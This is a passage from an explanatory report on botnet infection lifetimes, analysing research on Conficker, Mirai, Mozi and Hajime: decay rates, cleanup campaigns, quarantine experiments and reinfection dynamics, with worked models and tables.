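K is the ceiling, r the growth rate, t₀ the time at which the count reaches half the ceiling, and t_P the time of the peak. From the peak onwards, the curve is an exponential decay:

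bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P)).

H is the height at which the first curve ends, so the two curves meet. The decay rate, γ, measures how fast the botnet shrank.

The fitted curves reproduced 95% to 100% of the variation in the counts in every country (R² between 0.95 and 1). This is weak evidence for the model, because the counts rose and fell so much over six years that almost any curve with the right peak would have a high R². The logarithmic charts for Russia, Belarus and Germany are better evidence, because the decline in all three is close to a straight line, as it should be if γ is constant.

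SIR and the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long components last, fitted worse in almost every country. Asghari and colleagues calculated a margin of error for each parameter but cautioned that the margins have no exact interpretation and give only "some idea of the precision".

### The measured rates

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week. The annual decline is

1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = 0.37, or 37%,

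and the half-life of the total is

ln 2 / 0.009 = 77 weeks, or about a year and a half.

| | Decay rate per week | Decline per year | Half-life of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow countries | about 0.005 | 23% | 139 weeks |
| Median country | 0.009 | 37% | 77 weeks |
| Fastest countries | above 0.013 | over 50% | under 52 weeks |

The paper describes the decay as a fixed percentage each day, but it multiplies the rate by 52 to get the annual decline, so the rate is weekly. A model that used 0.009 as a daily rate would wrongly show the botnet shrinking by 96% a year.

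Belarus had the fastest decline, although its peak number of infections per subscriber was well above the median. A high peak did not necessarily mean a slow decline.

The rate γ, which Asghari and colleagues call a cleanup rate, is a net decay rate, the h − b of the balance equation, because computers were still catching the worm. Several organisations told the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, that their cleaned machines were infected again after a reboot, and the group wrote a "vaccination" program to prevent this. Rodney Joffe, who chaired the Conficker Working Group, told the International Business Times that as many machines returned to the infected group each year as left it. If he was exactly right, b equalled h and the botnet wasn't shrinking.

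The median figure therefore shows only that h was at least 0.009 a week. If there were no new infections, h was 0.009 and the average infection lasted 111 weeks. If nine computers caught Conficker for every ten that got rid of it, h was 0.09 and the average infection lasted 11 weeks.

### Did national cleanup campaigns help?

The Conficker Working Group had cut the operators off, but in its 2010 review it named cleanup as its biggest failure. By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had government or industry initiatives to clean up botnet infections in general, and Finland had run a similar one since 2005. Germany's centre, BotFrei, identified infected computers, informed their owners through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline.

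To test whether the initiatives made Conficker shrink faster, Asghari and colleagues ranked the countries by decay rate and checked whether those with an initiative tended to rank higher or lower than the rest. They found no clear difference. The p-value was 0.54, which means that if the initiatives had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 54% of the time. They also found no clear effect on the worm's growth or peak.

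This is good evidence against a large effect, but so few countries had an initiative that the test could easily have missed a modest effect. For example, if an initiative raised the annual decline from 37% to 42%, the difference would be hard to see among countries whose declines ranged from 23% to over 50%. Timing also complicates the test, because BotFrei opened in 2010 and its staff told the researchers that much of Germany's response to Conficker had happened before then.

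Asghari and colleagues considered whether the initiatives had missed the infected machines. Most of the bots were on the networks of consumer internet providers, where the initiatives concentrated their work. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to providers. The providers may have ignored it, since a botnet without operators seemed harmless and helping customers costs money. In that case the initiatives still failed to speed up cleanup, but the result is weak evidence of what happens when providers do act.

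Cleanup by internet providers may have worked in the Netherlands, although the national decay rate doesn't show it. Consumer providers' networks had 72% of the country's Conficker bots in 2010 but only 37% in 2013, and no other country with an initiative showed a comparable shift. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own cleanup programmes. The paper treats the Dutch figures as a minor exception and does not test whether the programmes caused the shift.

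Asghari and colleagues had more success explaining how bad the outbreak got. After they adjusted for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, an index of a country's information technology development and its rate of software piracy together accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy and similar development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, and this also stops automatic malware removal.

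The paper concludes that these factors influenced both the spread and the cleanup of Conficker, but its regression covers only the peaks. To explain the differences in decay rates, it looks at how quickly people replaced their computers.

### Old computers and second infections

Replacing an infected computer removes the infection from use even if the owner never noticed it. Windows 7 was not vulnerable to Conficker, so Asghari and colleagues compared the worm's decline with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista from January 2011 to June 2013. Across countries, the two rates of decline were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 would mean that the countries ranked in the same order on both). In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than XP and Vista did. Asghari and colleagues inferred that people with infected computers were less likely to upgrade than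 the average user.

That may be true, but a market share can fall even if nobody gives up an old computer. If 80 out of 100 computers run XP and people buy 60 new ones without it, XP's share drops from 80% to 50% although all 80 old machines are still in use. The market data also came from visits to websites, so an office computer that nobody browses with would hardly count. New infections could also have slowed Conficker's decline, even if infected machines were discarded as fast as any others.

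The infected computers remained a risk even after Conficker lost its operators. Asghari and colleagues compared six weeks of the Conficker sinkhole's log, from the end of 2014, with a log for GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet that stole banking details. About 284,000 addresses appeared in both, or 15% of the 1.9 million in the GameOver Zeus log. The overlap was surprisingly large, since each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers.

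Shared and reassigned addresses probably created some of the overlap, although address churn can also hide real overlap. When the researchers compared the logs day by day, the overlap was 6%, which they still considered substantial. They saw it as a reason for providers to clean up abandoned botnets, because a computer that still has Conficker is probably vulnerable to other malware too.

### Did the decline keep its pace?

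The median rate fits the botnet's earlier history fairly well. Senki's *Conficker Working Group* puts the number of infected systems at over seven million in late October 2009. *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone* (DiMino, 2009) gave 6.5 million that December, and Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported well over six million the following spring. If about 6.5 million remained at the end of 2010 and the number then fell by 37% a year, 1.1 million would have been left in September 2014. Asghari and colleagues put the number at nearly a million. This check is rough because the totals mostly count addresses and the median country may not be typical of the whole botnet.

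If the same decline continued from one million bots in September 2014, a little under 4,000 would be left in the autumn of 2026. Small differences in the rate change this estimate a lot over twelve years. A decline of 23% a year would leave about 44,000 bots, and one of 50% would leave about 240.

The forecast of 4,000 would probably be too low even if each country's rate of decline stayed constant. Suppose half of the million bots were in countries where the number fell by 23% a year, and half were in countries where it fell by 50%. At first, the combined total would fall at a rate of 0.0092 a week, almost exactly the median. After twelve years, the fast countries would have about 120 bots left and the slow ones about 22,000. The total's rate of decline slows every year because a growing share of the remaining bots is in the slow countries.

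Later worldwide figures are scarce, partly because people lost interest. Jisc (2014), which runs the network used by British universities, switched off its Conficker monitoring because it produced only a handful of alerts a day. Shadowserver's *Dashboard* publishes botnet statistics by country, but they cover at most two years, which is too short to connect a recent count with those from 2014.

The available figures suggest that the decline slowed. In October 2015 DomainTools reported over 700,000 infected addresses, compared with about 600,000 predicted by the median rate. That gap is too small to be strong evidence, but the article also described the sinkhole's traffic as having "largely plateaued". For July 2019 the median rate predicted about 105,000 bots, while *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gave an estimate of as many as 500,000 unpatched Windows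 systems. If both reported numbers are right, the average decline between them was less than 9% a year. However, the 2019 number is an upper estimate relayed by a journalist, so the real decline may have been faster.

A slowdown would not be surprising, because computers with more careful owners would have dropped out of the count earlier. Joe Stewart, a member of the original Working Group, told eWeek that many of the remaining computers were old and ran pirated software, and that their owners had turned off updates and had no motivation to fix them (*Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*).

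Antivirus statistics cannot fill the gap. Dark Reading's *Conficker* quotes the security company Trend Micro, which counted 2.5 million victims in 2012 and later well over 20,000 detections a month. Trend Micro's count covers only computers that run its software, so the 20,000 can't be compared with the sinkhole's 700,000 to show that Conficker nearly vanished.

The best long comparison comes from Hong Kong, which was not one of the 62 countries. The city's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, publishes each quarter's highest daily count of Conficker addresses. Its *Hong Kong Security Watch Report Q3 2014* (2014) shows a 26% fall in a year, from 3,527 to 2,597. *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2023 Q3* (2023), which covers the fourth quarter despite its title, gives 179. The Chinese-language *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季* (2024) gives 130 for the third quarter of 2024. The table compares these counts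 with two forecasts that start from the 2014 figure.

| Quarter | Addresses recorded | Forecast at Hong Kong's 2013–14 rate (26% a year) | Forecast at the median rate (37% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2014 | 2,597 | 2,597 | 2,597 |
| Q4 2023 | 179 | 153 | 34 |
| Q3 2024 | 130 | 122 | 24 |

Conficker's decline in Hong Kong barely slowed in ten years. Extrapolating from a single year of local data gives almost exactly the 2024 count, while using the international median rate gives less than a fifth of it.

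The match may be partly luck. HKCERT warns against comparing its figures directly. Its 2014 report used data from the security company Arbor Networks as well as Shadowserver, but by 2023 all its botnet data came from Shadowserver feeds introduced in 2021. If the new feeds detected only half as many of the infected addresses as the old sources, a comparable count for 2024 would be 260 and the average decline would be 21% a year instead of 26%. If they detected twice as many, the decline would be 31% a year, still below the median of 37%.

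## How long do Mirai infections last?

Conficker survives restarts, but Mirai runs only in a device's working memory, so restarting an infected camera removes it. The camera still has the same weak password, though, and another bot may find and reinfect it within minutes. A single infection can therefore end after an hour even if the camera spends most of the year infected. Researchers have measured both the length of single infections and the total time devices spend infected, and the results differ greatly.

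### Getting onto a device and off it

A Mirai bot sends connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for logging in to devices remotely. When a device answers, the bot tries ten default username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62. If one works, the bot sends the address and password to a server. A separate program called a loader then logs in, downloads a copy of Mirai that suits the device's processor, and starts it. According to Antonakakis and colleagues, Mirai then deletes its own file, gives its process a random name, and shuts down the device's login services and any rival malware.

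Deleting the file makes Mirai harder to find, but it also leaves the device with no copy of Mirai to run after a reboot. Çetin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by infecting and restarting seven vulnerable devices, including a printer, a home router and a satellite television receiver. They found no malicious process or traffic on any of them afterwards. One device still had the Mirai file in its storage, but the file didn't run.

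A restart also undoes Mirai's own changes. Griffioen (2022) explains in *Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the device starts its login service again and is as easy to infect as before. To protect the device, the owner has to change its password, put it behind a firewall or stop using it. On some devices, the owner can't change the password.

### Growth and decline

Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues found 834 devices scanning within the first minute and 11,000 infected within ten. In those early hours the botnet doubled about every 76 minutes, which in the balance equation means

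b − h = ln 2 / (76 minutes) = 13 a day.

Each bot was producing at least 13 new infections a day. Removal barely mattered at that stage, because even if the average infection had lasted only a day, h would have been just 1. Growth soon slowed, and the botnet took 20 hours to grow from 11,000 devices to 64,500. It would have taken a little over three hours if it had kept doubling every 76 minutes. By the second day, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Mirai accounted for half of all Telnet scans that reached the researchers' honeypots.

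The number of devices infected with Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new version began to exploit a flaw in the service that internet providers use to configure customers' routers remotely. By the end of February 2017, it had fallen to about 100,000.

The half-life of the total number of infections depends on where the measurement starts. It was about 35 days from the November peak, but about 100 days from late September, when there were 300,000 infections. Much of the faster decline after the peak came from the newly infected routers, which Deutsche Telekom and other providers patched quickly. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that those infections took a while to disappear because some routers had to restart before the patch took effect.

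The rest of the decline was uneven across providers. Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5% of its roughly 39,000 bots between September and February. It and two other providers, one in Latin America and one in Vietnam, accounted for 30% of all losses. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some providers had acted against Mirai. If so, the drop may overstate how many bots were removed, because a provider that blocks Telnet traffic stops new infections but also hides its existing bots from a network telescope.

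The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) gives another pair of counts, from the security ratings firm SecurityScorecard, which found 184,258 infected addresses from August 2016 to July 2017 and 34,062 from July to September 2017. The second count is 82% lower, but it covers only three months while the first covers twelve, and both include July 2017. A quarter of the first count is about 46,000, and the second count is only 26% below that.

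### A fast part and a slow part

In *The Mirai Botnet* (September 2017), Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, used scans of port 2323 to try to estimate how long Mirai would be around. A port is a numbered channel for a particular service. Telnet normally uses port 23, but some devices offer it on 2323, and the original Mirai scanned both. Few other programs scanned 2323, so the number of addresses scanning it was a convenient proxy for the number of early Mirai bots.

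A single exponential did not fit the decline well. Ullrich got the best match from a sum of two, as he had for earlier worms. Two-thirds of the infected systems belonged to a fast part with a half-life of 12 days, and one-third to a slow part with a half-life of 150 days. With t in days, the share of the original population that remains is

N(t)/N(0) = (2/3) · 2^(−t/12) + (1/3) · 2^(−t/150).

At t = 21 days, the first term is 0.20 and the second is 0.30, so half the population remains. The table compares this curve with a single exponential that also halves in 21 days.

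| Day | Fast part | Slow part | Total remaining | Single 21-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 2% | 25% | 27% | 14% |
| 150 | 0.01% | 17% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 365 | 0% | 6% | 6% | 0.0006% |

For a botnet that starts with 300,000 devices, the two-part curve predicts that about 18,500 will remain after a year, while the single exponential predicts that two will. The curves match at the start and on day 21, so a researcher who stopped measuring then could easily choose the wrong one.

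Both half-lives describe the total number of infected devices, and neither measures how long one infection lasts. Ullrich deliberately left out restarts because he reasoned that a restarted device would catch Mirai again almost immediately. In his account, a device leaves the infected pool only when somebody patches it, retires it or puts it behind a firewall. His 12-day half-life is therefore closer to a measure of how long a device stays in the pool, however many times it is reinfected.

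He also left out vulnerable devices that people were still buying and connecting, and thought they would only make one of the two parts larger. A single batch of new devices would do that, but a steady supply would keep the total from ever falling to zero. In a record about a year long, this could look like a slow part with a long half-life.

The choice of port 2323 is a bigger problem, because later versions of Mirai scanned it less often. Some of the decline therefore came from operators changing their code while the devices stayed infected. By September 2017 Ullrich was seeing 5,000 to 10,000 addresses a day on port 2323 and 100,000 to 150,000 on port 23. Other malware scanned port 23 too, but he still estimated that more than 100,000 systems were infected. That is no lower than the February count, which would have fallen to about 42,000 with a half-life of 150 days.

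Longer records confirm that Mirai as a whole did not keep shrinking at that pace. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) tracked Mirai's fingerprint on any port from January 2016 to May 2020. Daily counts fell steeply from their peak in late 2016 but were roughly stable from 2018 onwards. With the 150-day half-life from the slow part of the fit, they would have kept falling by 81% a year. In Egypt, infections did not peak until late 2017, probably because of newer versions. The 150-day half-life is best read as a property of the early versions that used port 2323.

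### The quarantine experiment

A fall in the total can't show what happens on an individual customer's connection. Çetin and colleagues came closer to measuring this by working with a European internet provider that had several million customers and already put infected ones in a walled garden, a quarantine where they could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice about the infection and advice on removing it. They could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, ask the staff for help, or wait 30 days.

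From November 2017 to April 2018 the researchers ran a randomised experiment. When a customer's address appeared in Shadowserver's daily report of Mirai infections, they assigned the customer at random to one of three groups. Forty customers went into the walled garden, with a clearer notice than the provider had used before. Another 40 received the same advice by email only. The remaining 43, the control group, heard nothing for 14 days, because the researchers didn't want to leave anyone exposed for longer.

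They compared these groups with 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017 using its old notice. They also compared them with customers on two networks where nobody received notices about such infections, one for businesses and one for a cheaper consumer brand. A customer counted as clean after 14 days only if no instrument recorded the infection again in the next 21 days. The last column of the table shows the share that would have been clean if infections had ended at a constant rate consistent with the measured median.

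| Group | Customers | Median infection time | Clean after 14 days | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 43 | 66 hours | 74% | 97% |
| Email only | 40 | 74 hours | 77% | 96% |
| Walled garden, new notice | 40 | 26 hours | 92% | over 99% |
| Walled garden, old notice | 97 | 27 hours | 88% | over 99% |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 51 hours | 74% | 99% |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 198 hours | 58% | 69% |

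The paper gives the business figure as 58% in its table and 55% in its text. With 62 customers, those percentages correspond to 36 and 34 clean connections.

After five days, 88% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 60% of the control group. The difference between the control group and the walled garden with the new notice was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The 92% figure is better evidence than the 26-hour median, because quarantined customers drop out of the infection data even if their devices are still infected.

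The evidence that email does nothing is weaker. Çetin and colleagues planned the experiment with groups of 40, which would have been enough to detect a difference of 10 hours if infection times had a standard deviation of about 11 hours, as they assumed. The actual standard deviation was over 140 hours. With that much variation, groups of this size are only enough to reliably detect a difference in average infection time of around 100 hours or more. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of an email that shortened infections by a day or two.

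The most surprising result was that three-quarters of the customers in the control group got rid of Mirai within two weeks, although nobody had told them they had it. Çetin and colleagues call this natural remediation, and they also saw it at four other providers in the same country. Restarts are the obvious explanation. They would also explain why remediation was slower in the business network, where more of the devices were routers, security cameras and videoconferencing equipment that companies leave running.

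### Why one rate does not fit

The control group's median was 66 hours, and 14 days is 336 hours, or 5.1 times as long. If the removal rate were constant, the share still infected would be

2^(−336/66) = 0.03,

so 97% would be clean. The observed figure was 74%. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation: with 43 customers the margin of error on the 74% is about 13 percentage points, although the median is uncertain too.

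A constant rate fits the first hour even less well. About 37% of the control group's infections appeared in the telescope data only once or twice and were gone within an hour. A constant rate with a 66-hour median would end only 1% of infections in that time. The real infections ended faster than a constant rate would predict at first and more slowly later, as they would if devices differed a lot.

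This could happen if, for example, roughly 37% of infections ended within an hour, another 37% had a half-life of four days, and the remaining 26% outlasted the experiment.

| Time since detection | Clean at a constant rate | Clean in the mixture | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 37% | about 37% |
| 66 hours | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 days | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| 14 days | 97% | 71% | 74% |

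The close match shows that the observed curve can arise even if each device's removal rate stays constant. Devices that people unplug every night drop out early, so those that run around the clock make up a growing share of the remaining infections. The match doesn't prove that there were exactly three kinds of infection, because the group sizes come from the data and the four-day half-life was chosen to fit the curve.

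Device type may be one of the differences. About half of the infected cameras and video recorders still had Mirai after 14 days, compared with a fifth of the routers and network storage units. This gap could be due to chance because there were so few devices (p = 0.1), and Çetin and colleagues could identify only 36% of the infected devices.

The removal rate calculated from this experiment varies more than twofold depending on which result is used. The control group's median gives an h of 0.25 a day, while the share still infected after 14 days gives 0.096 a day. Neither rate applies to the quarter of customers who were still infected at that point.

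Both rates may also be too low for Mirai infections in general. Shadowserver reported infections once a day and found only about a tenth of the addresses that the telescope did, so an infection that lasted an hour was much less likely to enter the study than one that lasted a week.

### Clean devices that stayed clean

If Mirai reinfects vulnerable devices within minutes, a restart shouldn't keep a customer's devices clean for weeks. Çetin and colleagues measured how quickly Mirai reinfected their seven laboratory devices by restarting each one and reconnecting it to the internet, three times per device.

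| Device | Average time to reinfection |
|---|---|
| Router | 1 min 50 s |
| Satellite television receiver | 5 min 35 s |
| Network storage unit 1 | 14 min 35 s |
| Printer | 19 min |
| Network storage unit 3 | 37 min 47 s |
| Network storage unit 2 | 47 min 9 s |
| Camera | none in 48 hours |

The camera escaped because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password, and bots attacked so often that it was nearly always locked.

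Real customers fared far better than the other six devices. For another five months, the researchers tracked the 97 customers who had received the old notice, and only five (5%) appeared in the infection data again.

Some of these customers had done more than restart a device. Of 60 people interviewed who remembered reading a notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password, 23 had reset something and one had thrown the device away. About a third of the quarantined customers misunderstood the problem and told the provider that they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. These customers took longer to get clean, but about 90% of them were clean after two weeks, the same as everyone else.

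This doesn't explain why most of the control group, who had no reason to change a password, also stayed out of the data for at least 21 days. Rival malware without Mirai's fingerprint may have taken over their devices, which would then have looked clean while still being infected. Çetin and colleagues thought this unlikely because overall Mirai levels held fairly steady and none of these customers reappeared in Shadowserver's reports or the honeypots, but those two sources covered only a small part of the infected network. Some devices may also have been online only briefly, such as a storage device that someone had taken to a friend's house. The researchers say they have no satisfactory explanation.

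The 66-hour median and the reinfection times of minutes are easier to reconcile, because the experiment measured how long a connection took to become free of Mirai and stay that way, a period that could include many separate infections. A router that restarted and caught Mirai again two minutes later counted as continuously infected.

### A second experiment

*Understanding the role of IoT end users in Mirai-like bot remediation* (Verstegen, 2019) repeated the experiment over eight weeks in 2019 with 177 customers of the Dutch provider KPN and its cheaper brand Telfort. Among KPN customers, 86% of the walled garden group were clean after 14 days, against 65% of the control group. The median infection time was 11 hours in the walled garden group and 81 hours in the control group. The difference between the groups was clearer than in the first experiment (p < 0.005), which strengthens the evidence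 that quarantine helps.

During the experiment, KPN's emails never went out, so the customers who should have received them became part of the control group. Telfort's quarantine page didn't load for many customers, who had no internet access and had to work out why from an email. The Telfort groups had only 16 or 17 customers each and showed no significant differences.

Again, most infections disappeared within four days, and few of the rest ended within the 14 days. If infections had ended at a constant rate, with a median duration of 81 hours, 94% would have been gone after two weeks, but Verstegen found that only 65% were.

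The 81-hour median may have little to do with cleanup. On 10 June a new version of Mirai began to infect devices through a flaw in Domoticz, a home automation program. On the afternoon of 14 June about a quarter of the bots that had appeared since the outbreak went silent within three hours, some permanently and some temporarily. Verstegen concluded that they had stopped scanning at the same time. This caused a sudden drop in the survival curves at 81 hours, the control group's median. Dozens of owners are unlikely to have restarted their devices on the same afternoon. More likely, something happened to the botnet or its operators, and some of the devices counted as clean were still infected.

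### Dating each infection

To measure separate infections, researchers need to know when each one began. They can work this out because Mirai's programmers made a second mistake, besides the fingerprint. Mirai picks its targets with a random number generator, which it starts from a few values, including the current time. The generator is so weak that one scanning packet is enough to work out those values. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (2020), Griffioen and Doerr used this to calculate when Mirai started on a device. If the same device later sends a packet with a more recent starting time, the old infection has ended and a new one has begun, even if the device never seemed to stop scanning.

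The researchers collected 300 million infection attempts with 7,500 honeypots and followed 39 versions of Mirai across some 200,000 devices. They found that devices often passed from one operator to another. Sometimes a restart ended the infection and a competitor infected the device before the previous operator could do so again, and sometimes a competitor removed malware that was still running. Mirai also tended to crash fairly quickly on routers, so an infection could end without anyone intervening. Infection lifetimes differed between versions and between networks.

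All of these count as removals in the balance equation, but they leave the device vulnerable. The first quarantine experiment counted quick reinfections as part of one long infection, so the removal rate for single infections must be higher than that experiment's 0.1 to 0.25 a day.

Griffioen also reports that Mirai would die out if only its bots spread it. Infections ended faster than the bots' scanning could replace them, and the operators made up the difference by repeatedly infecting vulnerable devices from their own servers. The size of a Mirai botnet thus depends partly on its operators' effort, as well as on b and h.

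### What providers can change

Most infected devices are on home connections, so Noroozian and colleagues examined whether internet providers contributed to the long decline. They compared 342 providers in 83 countries. At more than three-quarters of them, the number of devices reachable by Telnet or a common file transfer service had fallen, which should have left Mirai fewer ways in. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that this reduction had no significant effect on the number of Mirai infections.

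General security work did seem to matter. The quarter of providers that had cut other infections of household devices the most had 48% fewer Mirai infections than the quarter that had cut them the least. The same comparison based on infections of ordinary computers, mostly Windows malware, showed a difference of 29%. Providers that are good at removing one kind of malware may have more careful customers or newer equipment, so these comparisons can't prove that the cleanup reduced Mirai infections. But they agree with the quarantine experiments, which assigned the provider's action at random.

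### Surviving a restart

All these lifetimes depend on a power cut being able to remove the malware. Çetin and colleagues expected cleanup to slow down once that changed, and pointed to a 2018 report that a botnet called Hide and Seek could now survive restarts. Mozi, a later botnet, can also survive them on most of the devices it infects, according to *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023). Unplugging such a device doesn't remove the infection, so the high natural remediation of 2017 and 2019 can't be assumed for these devices.

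Mirai is still active after ten years. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites Cloudflare figures that rank Mirai traffic third among the common types of network-level flooding attack in early 2025. In Japan, JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) describes an increase in Mirai-like scanning between October 2025 and March 2026, almost all of it from foreign-made video recorders. The scanning addresses were also active on ports other than port 23 (Telnet), apparently in search of flaws in particular products, so a count based on Telnet alone would miss part of today's activity. Neither source measures how long the infections last.

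## Why can a botnet persist when most of its infections are brief?

Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, appeared in September 2019. Chinese police arrested its creators in mid-2021, and in August 2023 somebody sent the bots a kill switch, a program that stopped the malware and took its place. Yet *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) reports an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. Most infections seemed brief, with a measured median lifetime of 10.44 hours and a mean of 48.82 hours, but the number of infected hosts stayed roughly level for months.

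### A botnet without a server

Mozi bots scan the internet for devices with weak passwords or known flaws. Each bot carries a copy of the malware and passes it on to the devices it breaks into, so defenders have no download server to seize. The bots find one another through the same network that users of the file-sharing system BitTorrent use to find each other. Each bot keeps a list of 128 others and gives itself an identifier that begins with a row of eights.

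Mohammed and colleagues collected these lists with a crawler that ran for about four months. They also ran a reactive telescope on roughly 2,000 addresses for ten months. It completed the opening exchange of each connection, whereas an ordinary network telescope never replies, and this was enough to make a Mozi bot send its exploit. The exploit contains the command to download Mozi, so it identifies the malware much more reliably than a bare scan.

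The crawler found 172,706 hosts that the reactive telescope had missed. All but 6,065 of them had sent packets to a larger, passive telescope, which is good evidence that most were infected devices rather than other researchers' programs.

Some bots last much longer than the median and help hold the network together. A bot keeps a peer on its list as long as the peer answers its messages, so bots that stay online for weeks end up on more and more lists. Mohammed and colleagues found 710 of these "supernodes", each of which appeared on other bots' lists more than 5,000 times. Their mean lifetime was 13 days, and 83 of them were active throughout the measurement. About 97% of all bots had listed at least one supernode.

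Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing the supernodes could disrupt Mozi. This would probably disrupt the bots' communication more than their spread, because a bot can find and infect devices without its list of peers. The team could not identify the devices acting as supernodes, so some may be uninfected machines running a researcher's program that poses as a bot, which would also stay online and answer every message.

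### Brief infections and long-lived bots

Suppose Magpie has settled at a steady size. Every day it infects 100 computers. Ninety of them stay infected for six hours, and the other ten for 20 days. The median infection lasts six hours and the mean is 53 hours, not far from the figures for Mozi.

If 90 computers a day are infected for a quarter of a day each, and ten a day are infected for 20 days each, then at any moment about 22 computers have a brief infection and 200 have a long one. Long infections therefore account for about nine in ten of the computers infected at any moment, even though they are only one in ten of new infections.

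The long infections also cause most of the new ones. For the number of infections to stay level, each must cause one new infection on average before it ends. If all the computers scan at the same speed, a six-hour infection causes about 0.1 new infections and a 20-day infection causes nine. The botnet can therefore survive even though most of its infections end without passing the malware on.

In this example, Magpie's total has no half-life because b equals h, but a group of infections followed from their start still halves in six hours.

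Mozi's crawl data from before the kill switch show a similar mixture. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* reports an average of 25,774 identifiers a day between July 2022 and February 2023. Of these, 47% were new that day and 20% had first appeared the day before. The remaining third had been active for more than 24 hours when the day began.

### How many bots does Mozi replace each day?

In a steady population, the number of new infections per day equals the number of bots at one moment divided by the mean lifetime in days. Mozi's mean lifetime is 2.03 days, so about 6,100 infections would begin every day if its population were steady and 12,501 were the number of bots at one moment.

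That figure is too high because 12,501 is a daily count, not the live population at one moment. If N bots are present when the day begins and B more arrive during the day, the daily count D is

D = N + B.

In a steady state N = BL, where L is the mean lifetime in days, so

B = D / (L + 1) = 12,501 / 3.03 = about 4,100 a day.

The number of bots present at one moment is then about 8,400, a third less than the daily count.

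The crawler's record offers a check on this estimate. It contained about 350,000 different identifiers after roughly 120 days.

| Method | New identifiers per day | Identifiers after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Daily count treated as a count at one moment | 6,100 | 750,000 |
| Daily count corrected | 4,100 | 500,000 |
| Worked back from the crawler's total | 2,800 | 350,000 |

The correction removes more than half of the discrepancy. Part of the rest probably comes from the crawler, which ran from a single address and could easily have missed bots that were online only briefly. Mozi also generates its identifiers so poorly that two devices of the same type can end up with the same one. The lifetimes come from the reactive telescope, which was so small that a bot could be active for some time before its first recorded attack and after its last. If the true mean lifetime were 3.4 days instead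 of two, the formula would match the crawler's total.

The formula can also underestimate. For 2022 it predicts about 9,500 new identifiers a day, but the crawl recorded 12,141. A reasonable estimate is that Mozi replaced 2,800 to 4,100 identifiers a day in 2025, equal to 30% to 50% of those active at one moment.

### New identifiers on old infections

A Mozi identifier can disappear while its device stays infected, so the rate of 0.3 to 0.5 a day does not measure how fast Mozi is removed from devices. Unlike Mirai, Mozi copies itself into folders whose contents many devices run at startup. When such a device restarts, Mozi starts again and rejoins the network under a new identifier, so it looks like a new infection.

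Restarts alone could produce the crawler's total of about 350,000 identifiers. About 9,700 devices would generate that many if they stayed infected for the whole four months and each restarted every 3.4 days on average. In that case the true removal rate would be zero, so the identifiers show only that the rate was probably no higher than about 0.5 a day.

The researchers who crawled Mozi in 2022 thought that restarts caused most of the turnover. They pointed out that Mozi infects vulnerable devices quickly, its total size was stable, and nobody was adding new exploits. Their explanation is plausible, but they couldn't observe restarts directly.

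Hajime, another botnet of household devices, loses and replaces its bots even faster. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues counted bots by the cryptographic key each one creates when it starts. For much of early 2018, about 40,000 bots were active in any 20-minute period, but the team collected 10.5 million keys in four months, or about 84,000 new keys a day. That is about two a day for every active bot. The median key lasted about five hours.

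Some of those keys came from software updates, because a Hajime bot also changes its key when its main program is replaced. But the lifetimes were just as short in a ten-day period without such updates, with a median of 5.6 hours.

Herwig and colleagues tested whether restarts could explain the rest. Earlier research had found that home routers restarted about once a day in developing countries but about once a month in rich ones. If restarts caused most of the turnover, keys in the United States should have lasted longer than keys in India or Brazil. They generally lasted less time, so something else must have contributed, at least in Hajime. Possible causes include crashes and failed connections between the crawler and the bots.

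### The number of vulnerable devices

Even if every lost identifier were a real removal, Mozi could stay near its maximum size, because a cleaned device that remains vulnerable can soon catch it again. Let K be the number of devices that are either infected or open to infection, and let β be the number of new infections a bot would cause each day if all the others were still clean. As the botnet fills this pool, b falls to

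b = β(1 − N/K).

The total levels off when b equals h, which gives

N/K = 1 − h/β.

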